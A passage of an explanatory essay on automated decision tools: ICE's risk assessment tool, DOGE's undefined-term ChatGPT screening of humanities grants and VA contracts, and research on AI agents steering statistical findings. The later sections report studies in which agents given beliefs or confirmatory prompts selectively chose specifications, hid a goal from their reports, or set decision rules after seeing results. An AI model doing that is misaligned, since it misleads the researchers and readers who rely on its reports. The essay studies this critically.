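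Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after it became harsher, although it now recommended detention for many people it would previously have referred to a supervisor or recommended for release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone against the tool's advice.

Before the change, ICE staff had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. By contrast, criminal court judges in one study that Hausman cites overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow advice to detain so closely because they answer to their superiors, while judges are independent. If so, a similar update to a court's tool might have a smaller effect, although Hausman notes that research on criminal bail has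 also found large effects from changed recommendations.

### When officers change the tool

Earlier in the RCA's history, officers also influenced the tool. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied the 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and recorded how often officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool. According to them, the Obama administration had hoped that the tool would nudge officers towards less punitive decisions. Many officers disliked the administration's immigration policies, and some had sued over them.

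When ICE used the version of the tool that preceded the 2016 election, officers disagreed with roughly a fifth of its low security risk ratings but with less than 2% of its high ones. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may fear releasing the wrong person more than detaining someone they could safely have released. The cost rule leads to the same behaviour, because an officer who expects heavy blame for a bad release and almost none for a needless detention will detain people even when the risk is very small.

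Politics seems to have influenced the officers as well. The ICE officers' union endorsed Trump on Monday 26 September 2016. Officers objected to an average of 26% of low-risk ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but to 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday. The tool had not changed. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a couple of days, and the rate of disagreement also varied with the day of the week.

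The administration responded to the disagreement by changing the tool. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of its recommendations, often for drunk driving, because some field offices never offered a bond to anyone with a drunk-driving record. According to the memo announcing the January 2014 revision, ICE wanted the tool to match the decisions its staff were making and expected fewer overrides as a result. ICE raised low ratings because supervisors were detaining people despite them, but Evans and Koulish found nothing to suggest that people with low ratings had gone on to commit more crimes than expected.

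The evidence that officers shaped the 2014 revision is strong, because ICE itself said they did. It is weaker for the later revisions, because the 2015 revision followed the president's new priorities and the 2017 revision followed an executive order, although many officers presumably welcomed that order.

Koulish and Calvo's findings are consistent with Hausman's, even though in one study officers changed the tool and in the other the tool changed officers' decisions. Officers accepted the tool's recommendations to detain but resisted its recommendations to release. An administration that wanted more detention could get it by updating the software, while one that wanted less faced so many overrides that it made concessions.

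A falling override rate is a poor measure of whether a tool is improving. Officer disagreement fell from about 30% after the 2012 election to a low of about 4%. Some of that fall may have come from officers trusting the tool more, but some came from ICE rewriting the tool to match their decisions. Moving a group of people from "release" to "supervisor decides" also eliminates overrides for that group, because the tool no longer makes a recommendation that can be overridden.

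### "Staff can override it"

When reporters asked about the 2017 change, an ICE spokesman said staff could override the tool. His reply appears in the 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over the agency's records.

He was right about the procedure, and ICE staff had shown for years that they could reject the tool's advice when they disagreed with it. But they had almost never rejected it to release someone the tool had recommended detaining. Around 5% of people were still released after the change, though not necessarily through overrides, because the tool still left some cases to a supervisor.

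If officers had been judging each case on its merits, the update should have made little difference. People arrested in the second week of June were no more dangerous than those arrested in the last week of May, but they were half as likely to be released. The update also made release more difficult, because an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could no longer do so by accepting the tool's recommendation. In New York in 2018, by Hausman's count, 163 people received two low ratings. The tool left the decision to a supervisor for 144 of them and recommended detention for the other 19. The office released five of the 163.

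ICE could argue that its staff were obeying the president, not the software, and that a memo would have had the same effect. Hausman's study cannot rule this out. But officers carrying out an order are not exercising independent judgment either, so the argument doesn't support the spokesman's reply. The argument does suggest that the software mattered partly as a way of giving the order. A memo telling officers to stop releasing low-risk people would have been easy to recognise as a change of policy, and easier to challenge. Hausman concludes that agencies should make such changes openly, whether in software or on paper.

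### The lawsuit and the tool today

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE's New York office (*Velesaca v. Decker*). They argued that the office was detaining nearly everyone it arrested without the individual assessment that federal law requires. About a month later, a judge ordered the office to assess each person fairly. ICE disputed the allegations and said it had never had a "No-Release Policy", according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

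The two sides settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* lists the main terms. ICE must consider release, including release on bond or with remote monitoring, in every case the settlement covers, and must take account of vulnerabilities such as disability. Officers must document their assessments and undergo training, and the plaintiffs' lawyers receive regular data.

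The settlement did not lead to more releases. In mid-2025 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the New York office was violating the settlement, as Newsday reported. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4%, compared with about 16% and 13% before June 2017. The judge ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and extended the monitoring by a day for every day the agency fails to comply.

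Most of the period the judge examined fell under President Biden, so the low release rate outlasted the administration that had removed "release" from the tool. Perhaps detention had become the office's habit, in which case restoring the old recommendation might not have been enough to reverse the change.

It is unclear whether ICE still used the RCA in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 the government adopted a policy that, CBS News reported, made detention mandatory for everyone who had entered the country without formal admission. This would have given ICE much less reason to use the RCA, which advises on whether to release people.

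A federal appeals court in New York rejected the Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy in April 2026 (Montoya-Galvez, 2026). The same month, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described DHS as having broad discretion to release people the law does not require it to detain. ICE therefore still has to make the kind of decision the RCA was designed for, whether or not it uses the tool.

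## What happens when a language model must apply a term nobody defined?

ICE changed its risk tool's advice by rewriting tables of points. An official who uses a language model can change its output by rewriting one sentence of the prompt. The model can then sort thousands of documents within hours, even if that sentence depends on a word nobody has defined.

### From labelled cases to one sentence

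In supervised learning, an undefined term causes trouble early, when people have to label past cases. They may give the same case different labels and discover that they disagree, or they may find, as CarCorp did with "good leads", that they lack the records to settle on a label. Once the labels exist, the team can also use them to count the model's mistakes.

A language model lets people skip this work. Its developer trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and then to follow instructions. Given a prompt and a document *x*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including P("Yes" | prompt, *x*). This probability depends on how the writers of the training text used the words in the prompt, and on the developer's later adjustments. It does not estimate a share of known past cases, as a Smart Check score does.

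"DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) may mean a hiring policy in one text, a training course in another, and any attention to minorities in a third. A user who leaves the term undefined can't look up which meaning the model applied. Another model might apply a different one, and small changes in a prompt's wording can also shift the results.

In 2017 ICE asked companies for software to automate what President Trump called the "extreme vetting" of foreign visitors and visa applicants. The software would judge whether someone would become a "positively contributing member of society" and serve the national interest, phrases from one of Trump's executive orders. That November, 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to object. They said that, as far as they knew, nobody had defined or tried to quantify these traits, so the software would have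 to use proxies that might have little to do with them. ICE dropped the machine learning part of the plan in 2018.

The experts' objection applies equally to language models, but the practical obstacle is much smaller now. Anyone can paste a visa application into a chatbot and ask whether the applicant will contribute positively to society, and the chatbot will probably answer.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

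The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American federal agency that funds historical research, archives, museums and similar projects. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant recipients sued. The evidence appears in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling by Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the case.

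In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. In March the agency passed the ratings to two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had no experience of awarding grants.

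Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the matches into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". A list of words is a crude definition, but anyone who reads it can see why a grant matched.

Fox then used ChatGPT to find links to DEI in grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He pasted the grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet below the prompt. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

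Other parts of the set-up made the missing definition matter more. The phrase "relate at all" acts as a very low threshold, because almost any project with a public audience has some connection to inclusion. ChatGPT was allowed only two answers, so it could not report that a connection was slight or unclear. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, which might have shown what a project was about.

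The explanations are also weaker evidence than they seem. A language model writes its reply in order, so unless it works through the question first, it writes "Yes" and then a reason to go with it, which may have little to do with what produced the "Yes".

One of the grants gave $349,000 to the High Point Museum in North Carolina to replace an ageing heating and air-conditioning system. The Fortune article *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that ChatGPT answered "Yes" because better preservation would help give "greater access to diverse audiences". ChatGPT assessed 11 projects of this kind and flagged only this one and another at a museum in Vermont. The stated reason for flagging the Vermont project was environmental sustainability, which is not normally part of DEI.

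Two grants for veterans show what ChatGPT tended to treat as DEI. It answered "Yes" to a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans. It answered "No" to a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". The discussion series also focused on veterans, but specifically on Chinese American veterans.

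McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. This is possible, but it does not explain why ChatGPT answered "No" to nine of the 11 air-conditioning projects. The different answers may reflect the wording of the descriptions. Applicants had good reason to mention diversity, because the law that created the agency directs it to support projects that reflect the country's diversity, including the culture of minorities.

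### How many grants depended on the label?

Reports of the case give several totals, which count different things.

| Number of grants | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Terminated grants marked as DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists |
| More than 1,400 | Grants terminated |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

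The first figure comes from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs. Rogelberg gives it as 1,163, perhaps by counting the spreadsheet's heading row, and reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of these descriptions. McMahon also gives 1,057, but cites the list of terminated grants for it. DOGE's final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, so 1,057 probably includes grants that the staff flagged and ChatGPT did not.

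According to ACLS, Fox also marked every grant that the staff had flagged as involving DEI, so a "low" staff rating apparently counted as much as a "high" one.

Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a DEI mark was enough to end a grant. But if DOGE terminated between 1,400 and 1,477 grants and had marked 1,057 of them as DEI, it also terminated roughly 340 to 420 without the mark. It spared only about 40, so it terminated around nine in ten of the unmarked grants.

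DOGE also cancelled the grants because it wanted to save money and was suspicious of Biden-era grants in general. The grants it spared were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. A better definition might therefore have saved fewer grants than the total suggests, but the case is still good evidence of how a model sorts documents by an undefined term.

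### Who is responsible for ChatGPT's answers?

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was appropriate for choosing which grants to terminate. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox not to terminate a grant if the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

When the recipients sued, government lawyers argued that the cuts were a legal way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending, as Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The lawyers also argued that any classification of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, not the government.

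McMahon rejected this argument in her ruling of 7 May 2026, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, chosen the criterion and acted on the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it. He had pasted its explanations into his spreadsheets word for word. McMahon compared the defence to a lawyer filing a brief full of invented citations and blaming ChatGPT. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, those classifications are the government's own under the Constitution.

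Fox's testimony made this conclusion easier to reach, because he agreed with some of ChatGPT's most disputed answers. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. Fox agreed that it was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race". He said much the same about a film on the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust. His prompt had not defined DEI, and he accepted the meaning ChatGPT gave it. Responsibility would be harder to assign if an agency had checked every answer carefully and still missed some bad ones.

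McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because DOGE chose grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because DOGE used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select the grants. DOGE also had no legal authority to terminate the agency's grants, so the terminations would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application himself.

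She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

### The "munchable" contracts

DOGE had also used language models at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and other services for former members of the armed forces. An executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. The news organisation ProPublica (2025) obtained the code that Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, wrote for the review. He had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day.

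Lavingia told the model to label contracts that the VA could do without as "munchable", his word for cancellable, and it labeled more than 2,000 that way. Unlike Fox's single question, his prompts contained long instructions and many examples, but they left terms such as "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant" undefined. He also asked the model whether prices were reasonable without telling it what the VA normally paid.

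The model's decisions depended mostly on two vague instructions, one to spare contracts for "direct patient care" and one to flag work that the VA's own staff could do. ProPublica found that nearly every justification used some form of the first phrase, and that about a third included the claim that the VA could do the work in-house. The model flagged several contracts for internet service on these grounds. The VA was under a hiring freeze at the time, so it might not have had the staff even for work it could do in principle.

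The prompts also told the model to flag DEI contracts, again without defining the term. Yet it flagged very few for that reason, while ChatGPT labeled an air conditioning project as DEI. The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages were very unlikely to mention DEI. NEH descriptions, by contrast, summarized what a project was about and often whom it was for. An undefined term can therefore have a large effect in one system and almost none in another, depending on what text people give the model and what else they ask it to look for.

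Lavingia revised the prompts after seeing some results. The only clarifications that addressed past errors were about contracts the model had failed to flag. He told ProPublica that one set probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the tool was not "aggressive enough". Even if each correction was reasonable, correcting only the missed contracts increases the number flagged.

### "No contracts were terminated without human review"

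Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. He gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and he said no contract was terminated without human review. The VA also said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times.

This defence is stronger than Fox's. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, far fewer than the tool had flagged, so its staff cannot have cancelled everything on the list. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations among the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. But the VA did not disclose enough to show how many other flagged contracts it had cancelled, or whether the tool had influenced those decisions.

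It is also unclear how thorough the reviews were. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. ProPublica does not show that these limits applied to his list.

Review works best when the reviewer can reject the question the model was given as well as its answer. A reviewer who asks only whether an internet connection is direct patient care will agree with the model that it is not. To save a hospital's internet contract, the reviewer has to object that the hospital needs the connection even though it is not direct patient care.

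### Errors of fact and effects of definition

The veterans' tool got some contract values plainly wrong, regardless of how "value" was defined. It reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes Lavingia's system had given it an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in public databases, and Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

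The model described the internet contracts correctly, however. They provided internet service, which is not patient care in the ordinary sense. They ended up on the list because the prompt made distance from patient care a reason to cancel, so a more accurate model would probably have flagged them too.

Some cases involve both a failure to extract information and a problem with how the system handles doubt. The model extracted none of the details it needed from a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. It assumed the contract was for administrative or related support and labelled it "munchable", treating the missing details as grounds for cancellation. Lavingia could have instructed it to set such contracts aside for someone to read.

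We can separate the two problems in the humanities case by asking whether people who know the same facts would still disagree. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a scholarly edition of the laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". That reason is true but has nothing to do with DEI, so the answer is a mistake under any ordinary definition. By contrast, Fox and McDonald both knew what the Colfax documentary was about, but Fox thought it was DEI and McDonald did not.

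### What would a written definition have changed?

The obvious remedy is to define the term in the prompt. The table applies three invented definitions of a DEI grant to five projects that ChatGPT flagged. Each definition resembles a way people use the term.

| Project | Pays for diversity training or recruitment | Is mainly about a minority group or women | Has any link to inclusion or wider access |
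|---|---|---|---|
| Museum air conditioning | No | No | Yes |
| Whaling exhibit meant to be "inclusive" | No | No | Yes |
| Colfax Massacre documentary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edition of Roman laws | No | No | No |

The first definition would have spared all five projects and the second would have spared three. The third would have spared only the Roman laws, and only if ChatGPT had applied it correctly. A definition would therefore have helped little if Fox had chosen the broadest one. The president's order gave some support to a narrow reading, since it called for agencies to identify recipients of money to provide or advance DEI programmes, services or activities, and studying a massacre is not obviously any of those.

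Writing down a definition of DEI would have made the choice of definition visible, and Fox and McDonald could have found out in March that they disagreed about the Colfax documentary, instead of in a lawsuit the following year. They could also have each classified the same 50 descriptions by hand and compared their answers with each other's and ChatGPT's. That would have revealed unclear wording and mistakes, but DEI is a contested concept, and people who understand it well might still have disagreed about some grants.

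But a definition would not have made the policy lawful. The government argued that the court would have to check whether DOGE had classified each grant correctly. McMahon replied that accuracy did not matter, because DOGE had marked grants for termination over their perceived connection to DEI, real or not. A better classifier would have spared the grant for the museum's air conditioning but still cancelled projects for their viewpoint. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but she treated DEI as a viewpoint, so even a narrow definition could have led to the same First Amendment objection.

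The second definition might have made the government's position worse. When asked how he had decided what counted as a minority, Fox said it was anything focused on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". If he had put that in the prompt, ChatGPT might have classified the grants more consistently, but the prompt would also have been a written instruction to select grants by race and sex.

The veterans' prompts show the same limit, though they raise no constitutional question. Lavingia described direct patient care in some detail but didn't define phrases such as "proven efficacy". Even a complete description of direct patient care could still have left out the internet connection, the auditors who check medical bills and the mechanics who maintain the ceiling lifts. Doctors and nurses depend on all of them, so the main fault was the decision to treat support services as expendable.

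People can object to a definition only if they know about it. Lavingia published his code while he was still at DOGE, and contractors wrote to him to find out why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. Fox's use of ChatGPT became known only after McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest.

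## Can settings and stated beliefs steer an AI's research findings?

DOGE used language models to decide what to cut. Researchers use them in much the same way to produce findings. They have a model label thousands of texts, then run statistical tests on the labels. Some now have an AI agent run the tests too. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code.

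People could already steer a finding without falsifying any data. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices that a multiverse analysis varies, such as which cases to leave out. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. As with fairness hacking, someone who tries enough analyses will probably find a significant result by chance.

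*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists further choices that come with AI, including the model, the wording of the prompt and how random the model's answers are. Twelve prompts, three models and four randomness settings make 144 combinations, not counting the choice of statistical test.

### From wrong labels to wrong findings

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. LLM hacking occurs when researchers use a reasonable configuration of the language model and reach an incorrect conclusion. The risk is the probability of this for a configuration picked at random from the reasonable ones. The name refers to p-hacking, but the definition covers honest mistakes as well as manipulation.

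The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets of texts that people had already labelled. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto takes a left-wing or right-wing position on the economy. The researchers had 18 language models label the texts again, using five to seven prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test on the human labels and on every set of model labels, and counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

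| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels do not show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that they do show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds such a difference but reverses it | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so for GPT-4o it is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%, the lowest of the 18 models. The smallest models did little better than random labels. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one reduced the risk by about 14 percentage points, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion reduced it by only five.

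All of these models are now old, and newer ones probably label texts more accurately. But even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when the errors fall mostly in one group. Suppose two parties have 500 sentences each, and 100 of each party's sentences are really right-wing. A model labels 960 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, but all 40 errors are sentences from one party that it wrongly labels right-wing. That party then appears to have 28% right-wing sentences and the other 20%, a statistically significant difference even though the true shares are equal.

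A shift in *p* from 0.06 to 0.04 counts as a wrong conclusion, so some of the errors are minor. False positives were most common near the cutoff, at close to 70%, but errors remained frequent far from it. Some errors may also reflect a different definition, since a model that applies "right-wing" more broadly than the human coders did has not necessarily misread the text. However, Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, and they found that wrong conclusions were no less common in tasks with high human agreement.

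### Getting the answer one wants

A dishonest researcher can try several configurations and report the most convenient one. Baumann and colleagues checked how often at least one of their combinations of model and prompt would give a particular wrong answer. By choosing the combination, they could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real one, hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them.

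Even with only the seven best models, which would avoid the objection a reviewer might raise to a weak one, the researchers could still invent a difference 69.7% of the time and hide one 68.1% of the time. If a model has a 26% chance of a false positive and its errors are independent from one prompt to the next, five prompts give a 78% chance of at least one false positive. The seven best models offered at least 35 combinations of model and prompt but produced a false positive only about 70% of the time, so the models must often make the same mistakes. A dishonest researcher would still have a good chance of success, and the published paper would mention only one ordinary model and one ordinary prompt.

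### Which corrections helped?

The most effective protection was to have people label some of the texts. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human labels, model labels and statistical corrections. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the rate at 30% or more, because the model's errors remained in most of the data.

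Two statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the model's errors and adjust for them. Both greatly reduced false positives, and one brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also made missed or reversed differences much more common, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. A researcher claiming a new discovery might accept that trade-off, but someone checking whether a drug has side effects probably should not. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

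Choosing the model that performed best on a human-labelled sample reduced the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Prompt style seemed to matter very little, accounting for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model could explain. This is weak evidence against careful prompting, because the statistical model explained only about 15% of the total variation and treated accuracy, which a good prompt can improve, as a separate factor.

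### People with opposing views

In text labelling, the researcher still chooses the statistical analysis. An agent that carries out the whole study makes those choices itself, and its user can influence them too, perhaps just by mentioning what they believe. Most of the evidence on this concerns whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, a question human researchers had already studied.

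Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects support for welfare. The organisers had first asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to report a decrease. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also reports that other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

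This finding may be unreliable. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but found that they depended on a coding error, which had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the link between ideology and results was no longer statistically significant. Ideology may still have had an effect, but the human data are an uncertain benchmark for AI.

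### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs and had them analyse the same data. The agents worked on the immigration question and three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

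Each question had two personas, short descriptions of a role for the agent to play. One immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermined support for redistribution. The other wanted looser laws and thought that immigration might even strengthen support for social programmes. Both prompts asked for a rigorous analysis without asking for a particular result.

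The researchers ran 20 agents with each persona, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked in ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. In each round it fitted ten specifications, which are complete sets of choices about data, measures and statistical model. After 100 specifications, it picked one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

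On immigration, the two groups of agents differed by an average of 0.020, or two percentage points in the estimated change in support for welfare for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the human gap may be partly an accident, so the 72% means little. But the gap between the agents does not depend on the human data, and similar gaps appeared on the other three questions.

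The agents also disagreed when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.008 but was still in the direction of the agents' personas. A single shuffle can leave some accidental pattern, but both groups analysed the same shuffled data, so the gap had to come from their choices.

### Most of the reports passed review

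Reviewers found few serious errors, so bad statistics probably don't explain the results above. An AI reviewer built on a different model, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and Miao and colleagues based their results on those 137. The pass rates for opposing personas did not differ significantly.

Human reviewers were somewhat less convinced. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). Individual reviewers passed 69% on average and agreed only weakly with one another (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Before the review, another AI agent had checked each report and corrected its method of calculating uncertainty where necessary, so the pass rates reflect those corrections.

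The reviewers judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. Much like readers of a published paper, they saw a summary of the final specification but not the other 99. Reviewers in that position can catch a bad analysis, but they cannot tell whether an agent picked a good one because of its result.

### How the gap grows

The agents' logs show that agents with opposing personas got almost the same average results in the first round. The gap widened over the ten rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis, and widened again when each agent selected one specification to report.

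How agents measured immigration mattered a lot. An agent could use the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of the population born abroad, or the flow, meaning recent arrivals minus departures. Both are reasonable, but they measure different things. A country can have many long-settled immigrants and few new arrivals, and its voters may react differently to each group.

Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 specifications that had passed review, including some from agents without a stated belief. With other choices held equal, measuring immigration by the stock multiplied the odds of finding that immigration increases support for welfare by 0.11, and measuring it by the flow multiplied them by 5.3. An analysis that otherwise had a 50% chance of reaching that finding would have about a 10% chance with the stock and about an 84% chance with the flow. Compared with the other agents, those with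 the pro-immigration persona had 2.2 times the odds of using the flow and 0.62 times the odds of using the stock.

To see how the two stages add up, suppose every analysis of stocks gives an effect of −1 percentage point and every analysis of flows gives +1.

| Stage | Pro-immigration agent | Anti-immigration agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: both use each measure half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
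| Round 10: each uses its favoured measure three quarters of the time | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Report: each selects one analysis with its favoured measure | +1 | −1 | 2 |

Exploration creates the first point of the gap and selection adds the second. In the real data, both stages contributed substantially on all four questions. The choice between stock and flow was not the only source of the gap, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues made every agent use the stock and the same measure of support for welfare.

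The agents' notes suggest how exploration can become biased without any single bad decision. Two agents saw nearly the same negative estimates in an early round. The one with the anti-immigration persona recorded them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, and decided to examine changes within each country instead. That is a reasonable approach, and across all the logged analyses it made a positive conclusion slightly less likely. The bias came from unequal scrutiny, because only the agent whose position conflicted with the result looked for a flaw in it.

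### Two studies in which beliefs mattered less

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a much weaker effect of belief. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have political views that better fit their stated ideology. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

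They used five prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The fourth told the agent to search widely for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis, while staying within defensible practice. The fifth made this the agent's main goal and told it not to mention the goal in its report.

The share of reports that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the most aggressive one, depending on the question. The difference between the two prompts that only expressed a belief was modest. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected more than half of those with the last two prompts, compared with just over a fifth of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Unlike the reviewers in the immigration study, the auditor could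 see the search as well as the final report.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the immigration question with two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs with each of three prompts. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies changed some of their methods but hardly changed the results. Each agent's average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five of 20 runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

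The third prompt asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code went from supporting the hypothesis in two of 20 runs to supporting it in 18. Its estimates changed little, so comparing only those would have missed the shift in its conclusions. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which was within the margin of error. Codex supported the hypothesis in five runs, compared with three under the ordinary prompt.

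Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight plans included one, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule reported support.

The missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, though. Eighteen runs reported support and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also reported it. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule had done so. A written rule evidently gave little protection once the user had asked for a particular answer. In one run, Claude Code chose a rule only after seeing the results, and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction.

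### Why do the results differ?

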